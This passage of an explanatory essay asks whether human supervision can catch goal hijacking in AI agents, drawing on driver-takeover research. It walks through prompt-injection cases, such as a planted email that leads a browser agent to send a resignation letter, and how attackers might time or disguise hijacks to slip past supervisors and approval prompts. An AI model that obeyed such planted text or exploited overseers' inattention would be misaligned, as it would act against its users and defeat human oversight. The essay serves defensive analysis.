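# Is human monitoring a realistic backstop against sudden goal hijacking in autonomous agents?

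## What a human supervisor is asked to do, and what goal hijacking is

Many automated systems have a person assigned to watch them. Carmakers sell cars that steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to watch the road. Software companies sell agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as browsing, sending email or editing files) and tell users to check the important steps. The person watching is the supervisor, who is also the backstop, or last safeguard, if every earlier one fails. Whether a person can fill that role is less clear when an attacker causes the fault and it looks like ordinary work.

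Suppose a driver is on a motorway at 110 km/h in a car that has steered itself and kept its distance for forty minutes. Where the road divides, the car begins to steer gently towards the wrong branch without sounding an alert. The driver has to notice the drift, work out that the car isn't following the route, and turn the wheel. The car travels about 30 metres in every second this takes.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an exploit that the company's own attack-finding program discovered while testing Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An office worker asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the inbox contains an attacker's email with instructions written for the agent. The agent reads the email during the task, follows the instructions, and sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the worker's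 name. It never writes the out-of-office reply. Anyone watching the screen would have had to spot the resignation letter in a series of opening, composing and sending steps that the agent also performs when it is working correctly.

### The driver's job

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. According to a chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE, the driver is still driving at this level, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching under set conditions but must drive when the car prompts them to.

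The level describes what the driver is assigned to do, and people don't always carry out their assignments. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "role" to mean what the design expects of someone, so a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, warns that the better a system works, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise. Its remedy is to have the car check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, warn a driver who has drifted off, and finally stop if the driver doesn't respond. It also acknowledges that this monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task, so a driver who looks ahead while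 thinking about something else may well pass.

At Level 3, a takeover request is the car's alert for the driver to resume control. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget runs from the request to the moment at which control must have passed to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that researchers usually detect the first deliberate input as a steering-wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. An adequate budget must at least cover the takeover time, which varies a great deal between drivers and situations.

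All of that assumes the supervisor gets an alert. In a silent failure, the automation gives none, so the supervisor must notice the problem unaided. Silent failures can happen even in Level 3 cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, mentions rare situations, such as a mechanical breakdown, in which the car may not issue a takeover request. They are much more common at Level 2. UNECE accepts that a Level 2 system may fail to recognise some road conditions, and a car cannot warn its driver about something it has not detected.

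To catch a silent failure, the driver needs what psychologists call situation awareness. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what happens next. The driver at the fork must see the wheel turn, understand that this lane leads off the motorway, and picture where the car will be in three seconds. A driver can see the wheel turn without understanding what it means or anticipating where the car will go.

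This kind of awareness is hard to maintain while nothing happens. People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Fatigue is a related problem. Liang and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring among its causes, and add that a driver can be fatigued without being drowsy.

### The agent user's job

Few people watch a software agent continuously. Instead, the agent usually shows an approval prompt, which asks for the user's permission before it takes an action. OpenAI's browser agent does this before certain consequential steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and the company tells users to check that the action is correct and that any information it shares is appropriate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of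 April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Many also let the user set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may access.

An agent that shows an approval prompt waits for the user's answer, whereas a Level 2 car carries on unless the driver acts. But Wang and colleagues describe how a single request to a coding agent, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins, can produce dozens of prompts, one for every file write, shell command and call to another service. Approval fatigue is the habit, formed by repetition, of approving prompts without reading them. Products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of prompts, but each use of it widens the set of things the agent does without asking. Another way to reduce the user's workload is an automated reviewer, a separate model or program that checks an agent's proposed actions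 and can block them before they run.

### How planted instructions take over an agent

In goal hijacking, an attacker replaces the goal an agent is pursuing, so that the agent acts for the attacker while seeming to work normally. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, put goal hijacking first on its list for AI agents. The best-documented method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads or sees, such as a web page, an email or a road sign, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

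In a direct injection, the attacker types the input to the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties in an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls some of the source's content and needs no access to the user or the agent.

The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and outside material as one text. Software around the model first combines the developer's standing instructions with the user's request. If the task calls for outside material, such as the unread emails in an inbox, the software fetches it and adds it to the same text. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that these sources deserve very different levels of trust,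 yet all pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. The model then produces the most likely continuation of the sequence. This can be an answer for the user or, in an agent, a tool call, which is a structured command that the surrounding software carries out. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore cause the agent to send a message that the user never wanted to send. The software adds the result of the call to the sequence, and the agent continues from there.

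Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in fetched material, which makes obedience to planted text less likely but does not rule it out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds.

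Planted text does not have to read like an order. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Acting on the email is right only if the claim is true, and the wording is the same either way. They also wrote pairs of business emails that are identical except for one clause, which in one version says that the recipient's assistant already has authority to act. Their experiments were on models, so they don't show how well people would judge such emails. A user may have information the model lacks, such as a memory of whether the trip took place.

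*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of injected text in an agent's input from a successful attack, since the agent can ignore the text and finish the user's task. A suspicious email in the inbox is therefore weak evidence about what the agent is doing, and a supervisor has to look for evidence in the agent's actions.

### How a hijack differs from a malfunction

A Level 3 car is built to detect when it reaches the limits of what it can handle and to call for help. A hijacked agent has not reached such a limit, because all its parts work and it is competently pursuing someone else's goal. Usually nothing sets off an alarm, so a hijack is by default a silent failure for the supervisor.

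Ordinary faults also occur whether or not the supervisor is alert, while an attacker may be able to choose a moment when the supervisor is likely to be inattentive. For example, the attacker could send the email late on a Friday, or place the instruction where the agent will reach it late in a long task, after the user has approved thirty harmless steps. Attackers can't always control the timing, since someone who plants text in a web page can't decide when an agent will visit. But because attackers sometimes can, a supervisor's record of catching random faults is weak evidence that the supervisor would catch attacks.

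Hijacks are probably hard to catch mainly because each action can look like part of the job. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences against injection, gives the example of a file update that the user requested and a file change that the attacker wants. Both call a tool that can modify data, so a log of tool calls would show the same kind of entry for each. To tell them apart, the supervisor has to check which file is affected, what the change is, and whether the user requested it.

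Hijacking can also distort the information a supervisor reads. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda analysed a real phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. If the instructions worked, an assistant summarising the inbox could present the fraudulent email as legitimate or urgent. A user who relied on that summary would be using the agent's own account to check its work. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

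### Notice, recognise, stop

A supervisor prevents harm only by noticing that something has changed, recognising the change as wrong, and stopping it, all before the harm is done. Counting from the agent's first wrong action, the condition is

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{recognise}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until the supervisor notices the change, $T_{\text{recognise}}$ the further time needed to judge it wrong, $T_{\text{stop}}$ the further time until an intervention takes effect, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ the time until the harm is done. If noticing, recognising or stopping never happens, its time is infinite and the condition fails.

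In a Level 3 handover, the takeover request alerts the driver, so the remaining requirement is close to the familiar one that takeover time fit within the time budget. Meeting that requirement is necessary but may not be enough, because takeover time ends at the driver's first input and the car still has to respond. For an agent that sends email without asking, $T_{\text{harm}}$ can be a fraction of a second, which is too short for a human to react. An approval prompt holds back the harm until the user answers. This removes most of the time pressure, and preventing the harm then depends almost entirely on whether the user recognises the action as wrong.

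None of these times is fixed. They vary with the person, the moment and the attack, so the useful quantity is the probability that the condition holds. Write $N$ for the supervisor noticing the change before the harm is done, $R$ for recognising it as wrong before then, and $S$ for stopping it before then. The chance that the supervisor prevents the harm is

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(N) \times P(R \mid N) \times P(S \mid N, R)$$

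The second factor is the chance that the supervisor recognises the change, given that they have noticed it, and the third is the chance that they stop it, given both. Because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, the formula holds exactly even if the steps are not independent. UNECE uses a related idea, "controllability", for the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition has arisen. Splitting the supervisor's share of that probability into three factors helps in reading experiments, since most of them measure only one or two. In a simulator study with a loud takeover request, for instance, the alert takes care of the noticing and much of the recognising, so a good result is mainly evidence about stopping.

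An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Say a supervisor notices 80% of hijacks in time, recognises 70% of those as wrong, and manages to stop 75% of the ones recognised. None of these figures looks alarming by itself. Together they give

$$0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

so 58 hijacks in 100 succeed. Making the last step perfect, with an instant and infallible stop button, raises the total only to 0.56. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, and the attacker has every reason to work on that factor: if a better disguise cuts recognition from 70% to 20%, the total falls to 0.12. Repetition also favours the attacker. Against five separate attempts, with the original odds each time and the outcomes independent, the chance of stopping all five is 0.42 to the fifth power, or a little over 1%.

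The formula does not account for false alarms. A user could push recognition close to 100% by rejecting anything odd, but would then also reject a lot of legitimate work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that automated defences cannot avoid this trade-off, because a rule strict enough to refuse every false claim of authority will also refuse some true ones. A person can sometimes settle the matter by phoning the department head, but this takes time, and few users would do it for each of thirty prompts.

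## Four views of whether human supervision works as a backstop

Few people claim that a supervisor will catch everything. They disagree about whether supervisors catch enough to be relied on, what would make them better at it, and who should take the blame when they miss something. Published positions fall roughly into four groups, though several companies and writers hold parts of more than one.

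### A person who can watch and interrupt is a workable last safeguard

In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent that browses websites, fills in forms and runs code on its own virtual computer, and told users "you're always in control". According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent shows approval prompts, and some critical tasks, including sending email, also require the user's active oversight in a "Watch Mode". The agent narrates its actions on screen, and the user can pause it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. Interrupting it usually loses little progress, because the agent tries to continue from where it was once the user hands back control, though it sometimes has to restart the run or prompt the user again (OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*). OpenAI now marks the launch post as outdated, but its later advice to users of the Atlas browser also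 relies on confirmation before consequential steps.

The company treats user confirmation as one of several defences against injection. It also trains the agent to recognise and resist planted instructions, monitors for attacks, and has the agent refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. It claims only that confirmation by the user "further reduces the risk of harm". The case for this position depends on the claim being that modest, because the last safeguard in a series can be mediocre and still be worth having. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and the earlier defences stop 980. A user who stops only half of the remaining 20 still prevents ten successful attacks in exchange for reading some prompts.

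That calculation assumes that the attacks reaching the user are no harder to spot than the rest, which is optimistic. An instruction plausible enough to fool a trained model will probably lead to actions that look plausible to a person too. But people also know things that the model doesn't. The office worker in OpenAI's Atlas example knew they weren't resigning, and would surely have refused a confirmation request that displayed the resignation letter, provided they read it.

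Carmakers take a similar position on Level 2 automation. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the distinguishing feature of such a system is that the manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible for safety. The case for this arrangement is that the driver has a licence, sits at working controls, and would be watching the same road without the automation.

The European Union has written the idea into its AI Act. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act counts a system as high-risk because of what it is for, such as screening job applicants. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do several things:

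- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The article describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. This comes close to a legal definition of a backstop. Under the article, one person's check is not always enough. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

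Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. There is therefore no record yet of how well supervisors perform under the article. The article also has limited application to the two cases described earlier, because separate vehicle law governs the approval of cars and an assistant that drafts office email is not normally high-risk.

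Microsoft aims to support human supervision by setting rules for the model's behaviour. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, published in September 2026, that is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules would make stopping an agent more dependable, since it could otherwise find a way past the stop button, but the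 supervisor would still have to notice the hijack and recognise it as wrong.

### People cannot do this job reliably, so assigning it to them mainly shifts blame

The classic statement of the opposing case is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which concerns industrial plants and aircraft. In her account, designers automate a process partly because human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

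Watching fails because even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Taking over fails partly because manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose an unusual fault both fade without practice. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand also knows its current state and where it is heading, while one who has only been watching has to work this out after the trouble starts, when there is least time. Better automation makes all this worse, because the operator gets less practice and the remaining failures are the ones nobody foresaw.

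Bainbridge also points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and from more information, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That may be a tolerable test for random faults, since a broken controller often produces results that look broken, but an attacker who hijacks an agent can aim for results that look acceptable.

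Koopman applies the argument to cars with a hypothetical feature that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, or will switch it off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox and criticizes Article 14 for neither acknowledging nor seriously addressing such problems. That is a little unfair, since Article 14 does mention automation bias. But it asks that supervisors be able to stay aware of the bias, and awareness is weak protection against it.

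Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton ran a simulator study in which drivers detected fewer hazards as a 40-minute automated drive went on. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), Greenlee concludes that expecting "reliable, attentive oversight" from a driver during automation "is untenable". The participants also found the monitoring difficult and stressful, so boredom doesn't fully explain the decline.

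*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, suggests why companies and regulators might go on assigning people to supervise automated systems even if the job is beyond them. Elish argued that when a complex automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator can end up taking the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

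In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh extend the warning to users of software agents. They cite OpenAI's phrase "always in control" as an example of casting the user as the responsible party, and worry that users will be "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Manheim and Homewood make a related complaint about having people approve decisions a computer has already made. They argue that if the system wasn't built to respect the approver's judgement, the approval is a "veneer" over an automated process.

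A company can also benefit financially from naming a human supervisor. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in many US state laws on automated vehicles, which apply only from Level 3 upwards. A company that describes its car as Level 2 avoids those laws, even if the car behaves much like a robotaxi, and can blame the human for a crash. Approval prompts could shift blame to software users in a similar way. If the office worker had clicked "approve" on the resignation letter without reading it, the log would show that the user authorised it, and the attacker might never be identified.

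This position combines a claim about ability with a claim about blame, and neither depends entirely on the other. A supervisor who catches one hijack in three is unreliable but still prevents some harm, and it may be unfair to blame that person for missing the other two. The evidence about ability also doesn't cover every kind of supervision. Bainbridge and Greenlee discuss people who must keep watching and decide for themselves when to act. An approval prompt interrupts the user and waits for an answer, so the case against prompts has to be that people stop reading them or cannot judge what they read.

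### Supervision can work if the supervisor has knowledge, visibility, control and time

Passi and Singh accept most of this criticism and still think that agents will always need human oversight, because failure is a normal part of how agents work. The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the software carries the plan out, and something can go wrong at each conversion. What they reject is the belief that putting a person into the process is enough. They set four conditions for effective oversight:

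- *Knowledge.* The user understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- *Observation.* The user can see and interpret the intermediate steps, the information retrieved and the tools used, as well as the final output.
- *Control.* The user can direct the work, for instance by limiting which tools and data the agent may use or by forbidding certain actions.
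- *Intervention.* The user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent in time to prevent errors from compounding.

Intervention depends on observation, knowledge and control. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they studied concentrate on intervention, and to some extent on control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. In the formula for preventing harm, the makers have worked mostly on stopping, while observation mainly helps with noticing and knowledge mainly helps with recognising.

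People can have access to information about an agent's work and still be unable to use it. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and a user checking their work would have had to read a 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh therefore want makers to show users less, selecting the cues that reveal a consequential problem while the user can still act. They also want agents to stop for inspection at a few well-chosen points. Employers should decide in advance who may halt an agent or revoke its passwords, and give those people the time, training and authority to do it.

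For the office worker with the hijacked inbox, the four conditions might look like this. The worker knows that a stranger's email can contain instructions for the agent. The screen shows that the agent began writing to the chief executive immediately after opening such an email. A setting lets the agent draft messages but not send them, so the letter stays in the drafts folder until the worker has had time to read it. None of this requires exceptional alertness, and the setting would prevent the harm even if the worker missed the cue.

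Koopman makes a similar case for cars. Cameras should track the driver's eyes and detect distractions such as a phone. Koopman wants this monitoring to develop into active management of attention, because monitoring alone isn't enough. The car should help drivers stay engaged and withdraw the automation from those who don't. When a driver ignores the warnings, the car should shift to a safer way of driving before it makes the final stop that United Nations rules already require. It should also enforce its own operating limits, because drivers can't be expected to know exactly how faded a lane marking must be before the camera stops detecting it.

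Supervision also depends on the supervisor having enough time to react. Koopman writes that an automated drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in "a handful or two of seconds", while a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain awareness of the situation. A safe design must allow for human reaction times, which limits what the supervisor can be responsible for. Koopman separates limitations, which a driver can understand and prepare for, from misbehaviours such as sudden swerving or acceleration. Misbehaviours that an ordinary driver could not correct in time are design defects, and Koopman says nobody should blame the driver for them.

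A hijack is hard to classify as a limitation under that distinction. Drivers can learn that a car struggles where exit ramps split because it struggles there repeatedly, but they have no such experience of a new kind of attack. So by Koopman's standard, a violent manoeuvre caused by planted instructions would be the manufacturer's failure, and a human supervisor could at most be expected to catch slower or milder manoeuvres. Passi and Singh likewise write mostly about ordinary failures, such as misread goals and lost context. Their conditions still make sense against an attacker, but the attacker may be able to tamper with the cues that the user has learned to trust.

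Positions of this kind also risk becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a supervisor misses something, a defender can reply that one of the conditions was not met. Manheim and Homewood agree that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they require intentional design and a substantive argument that the system, as built, achieves it. This requirement helps because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the supervisor.

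### Software should do the routine checking and people should make a few important decisions

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer, rather than the user, the default judge of the agent's actions on most plans for individuals and teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each tool call goes to a classifier, a model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Safe actions go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The classifier is never supposed to allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a user who wants one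 of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. But they reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, which suggests that people still exercise judgement when the question is worth their time, and that dozens or hundreds of small security questions a day make them less careful. Without automated review, people would not necessarily check each action, since a quarter of interactive sessions already start in a mode that skips the permission checks. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the people did.

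The two percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. So the gap between 3% and 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a malicious one. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes with it.

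Even so, the company says that the classifier reduces risk without eliminating it, and it still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). OpenAI, which had told users they were always in control, has made a similar move. Its coding agent, Codex, now also offers an "Auto-review" permission mode, in which software takes over some of that control.

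Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion from control engineering. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for after-the-fact review and for policy. A person stopping a hijack in progress is exercising control, which needs either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement. They write that advance limits are sometimes the only viable strategy, because the system runs too fast or involving people costs too much. A car's fuel injectors, for example, fire too fast for anyone to supervise each stroke, so engineers define the limits beforehand and a program enforces them.

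They say programmed limits can suffice without a human only if the designers can formally describe every relevant system and situation. Designers can do this for a fuel pump, but not for most software agents. A program can stop an agent with inbox access from sending email outside the company, but the resignation letter went to the worker's own chief executive, and no fixed rule about recipients would have blocked it without also blocking ordinary mail. Anthropic instead uses a model to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for, which covers more cases but brings back the possibility of misjudgement.

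Bainbridge's problem of the broken alarm also applies here. If the automated reviewer handles everything routine, the person sees only the cases it escalates and has no chance to notice the ones it wrongly allows. The escalated cases are likely to be hard, and the person will have to decide them without having followed the work. Defenders can reply that someone who gets three serious questions a week will read them more carefully than someone who gets fifty trivial ones a day. That is a reasonable guess, and it can be tested.

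### The factual questions that divide them

Part of the dispute is about who should fairly be held responsible for a missed attack, which no experiment will settle. Much of the rest is about facts.

The simplest question is whether a human has time to intervene. If a hijacked car can cause a crash in two seconds, even a careful driver who needs five to react can't prevent it, and the question becomes what the car can prevent by itself. Time hardly matters when an agent has to wait for approval. The hard cases are in between, such as an agent that takes twenty steps a minute while its user is free to press stop.

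Whether supervisors stay attentive matters most to those who would rely on people watching agents and interrupting them. Average performance over a short test is weak evidence of this. A better test would measure the same people after an hour, or after their hundredth harmless prompt, with a system that has never failed them. A steep decline would support Bainbridge's view. It would also strengthen the case for automated review, provided that attention recovers when supervisors get fewer, more important questions.

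An attentive person may still fail to recognise a plausible change. If people miss a blatantly dangerous action in an experiment, they will presumably miss a disguised one too. Catching the blatant action is much weaker evidence that supervision works, because a real attacker would choose something harder to spot.

Much of the evidence comes from driving, and it may not transfer to software. Drivers have one task, a continuous view of the road and their own safety at stake. Agent users often start a job and turn to something else, then judge it from a few lines of text. But unlike a moving car, an agent can be made to wait. Driving studies could therefore overestimate how well agent users notice problems and underestimate how well they can stop them.

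Passi and Singh, and Koopman, need evidence that design helps. That evidence would need to compare supervisors with and without a given aid when they face failures the aid's designers did not anticipate. Keeping a driver's eyes on the road helps only if the driver then catches more problems on it.

The case for automated checks depends on whether they judge the same actions better than people do, counting both false alarms and missed attacks. If software and people miss different attacks, using both will stop more than either would alone. But if people catch almost nothing that the software lets through, keeping them in the process adds little protection and mainly provides someone to hold responsible.

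## How quickly drivers take over when the car asks

The easiest way to study whether a person has time to intervene is to look at cars that detect they are reaching their limits and issue a takeover request. This is also the case most favourable to the driver. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on it, nearly all in driving simulators. Typically, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or playing a game on a phone. An alert sounds a few seconds before the car reaches a crashed vehicle or a stretch without lane markings, and the researchers time the volunteer's response.

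### From the alert to the first input

The driver has to notice the alert, look up, work out what is happening, choose a response, and get hands and feet back to the controls before steering or braking. These steps overlap. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) cites simulator studies in which drivers first looked at the road within about 2 seconds on average, and a test-track study in which they took about 3 seconds. Moving the hands back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert, especially if they have far to travel.

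Takeover time covers all of this, up to the first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of measurements, drawn from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Its 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

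The top of that range is an outlier from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reanalysed the same data and found no other mean above 8.7 seconds. These figures are group averages, which vary less than individual drivers do. They also leave out drivers who never responded, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge makes drivers look faster than they are. In 34 of the 520 cases the car made no request, so the time was measured from the hazard itself.

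Professional test drivers take over faster. In *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed field tests of self-driving cars in California from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the data cover 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean works out at 1.14 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, a separate analysis of Californian tests, gives mean times after system failures of 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds. Since times can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some of these drivers took several times longer than average.

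The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds may partly reflect a difference between real cars and simulators, as Liang and colleagues suggest, but the drivers also differed. California required test drivers to monitor the car at all times and be ready to take control immediately, so they should have been watching the road, with no phone in hand. They also had practice. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The times were also measured differently. California's measurement ends when the driver has "assumed manual control", which need not be the same moment as the first turn of the wheel in a simulator.

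Expert drivers may also watch a car that doesn't require watching. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a mock Level 3 car in Dutch traffic jams, with a hidden human driving. The assessors kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without being asked. They had been told to monitor the system, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would behave in their own Level 3 car. An ordinary owner who bought the car to read on the motorway will probably behave more like the simulator volunteers than like either group of professionals.

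### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts the mean takeover time from the conditions. In their baseline, a Level 3 car sounds an alert when a collision is no more than 8 seconds away. The driver is looking at something other than the road, isn't holding anything, and doesn't have to allow for other traffic. In the table, one condition changes at a time.

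| Change from the baseline | Predicted mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver must allow for other road users | 2.58 s |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency, such as a collision 8 to 15 s away | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency, such as no foreseeable collision | 3.43 s |

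Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, so takeover time is partly a choice. When drivers have more time, they take longer and check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, as people also do when they brake in ordinary driving with time to spare. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. A fast takeover isn't necessarily safe. Several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found fast but hazardous responses, with hard braking or sharp steering, when the time budget was short or the driver's mental workload was high.

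Traffic slows takeovers because drivers have to look around before they can safely change lanes. Liang and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in which young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

Liang and colleagues conclude that mentally demanding tasks tend to lengthen takeover time, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect for tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind. They did find clear effects for visual tasks and for anything held in the hand. Zhang and colleagues' account is more convincing, at least for the driver's first input, because it draws on more experiments. A preoccupied driver can presumably grab the wheel as fast as anyone and still not know how to respond. Age had no consistent effect on takeover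 time, even though reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate with caution.

### Why a budget based on the average fails slow drivers

Most drivers take over in about 2 or 3 seconds. Nobody is much faster, but a long tail of drivers is much slower. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the mean can leave the slower drivers too little time to avoid a crash.

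A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. The young drivers in medium traffic had a mean takeover time of 3.32 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.44. Suppose that individual times $T$ follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities of this kind. Then

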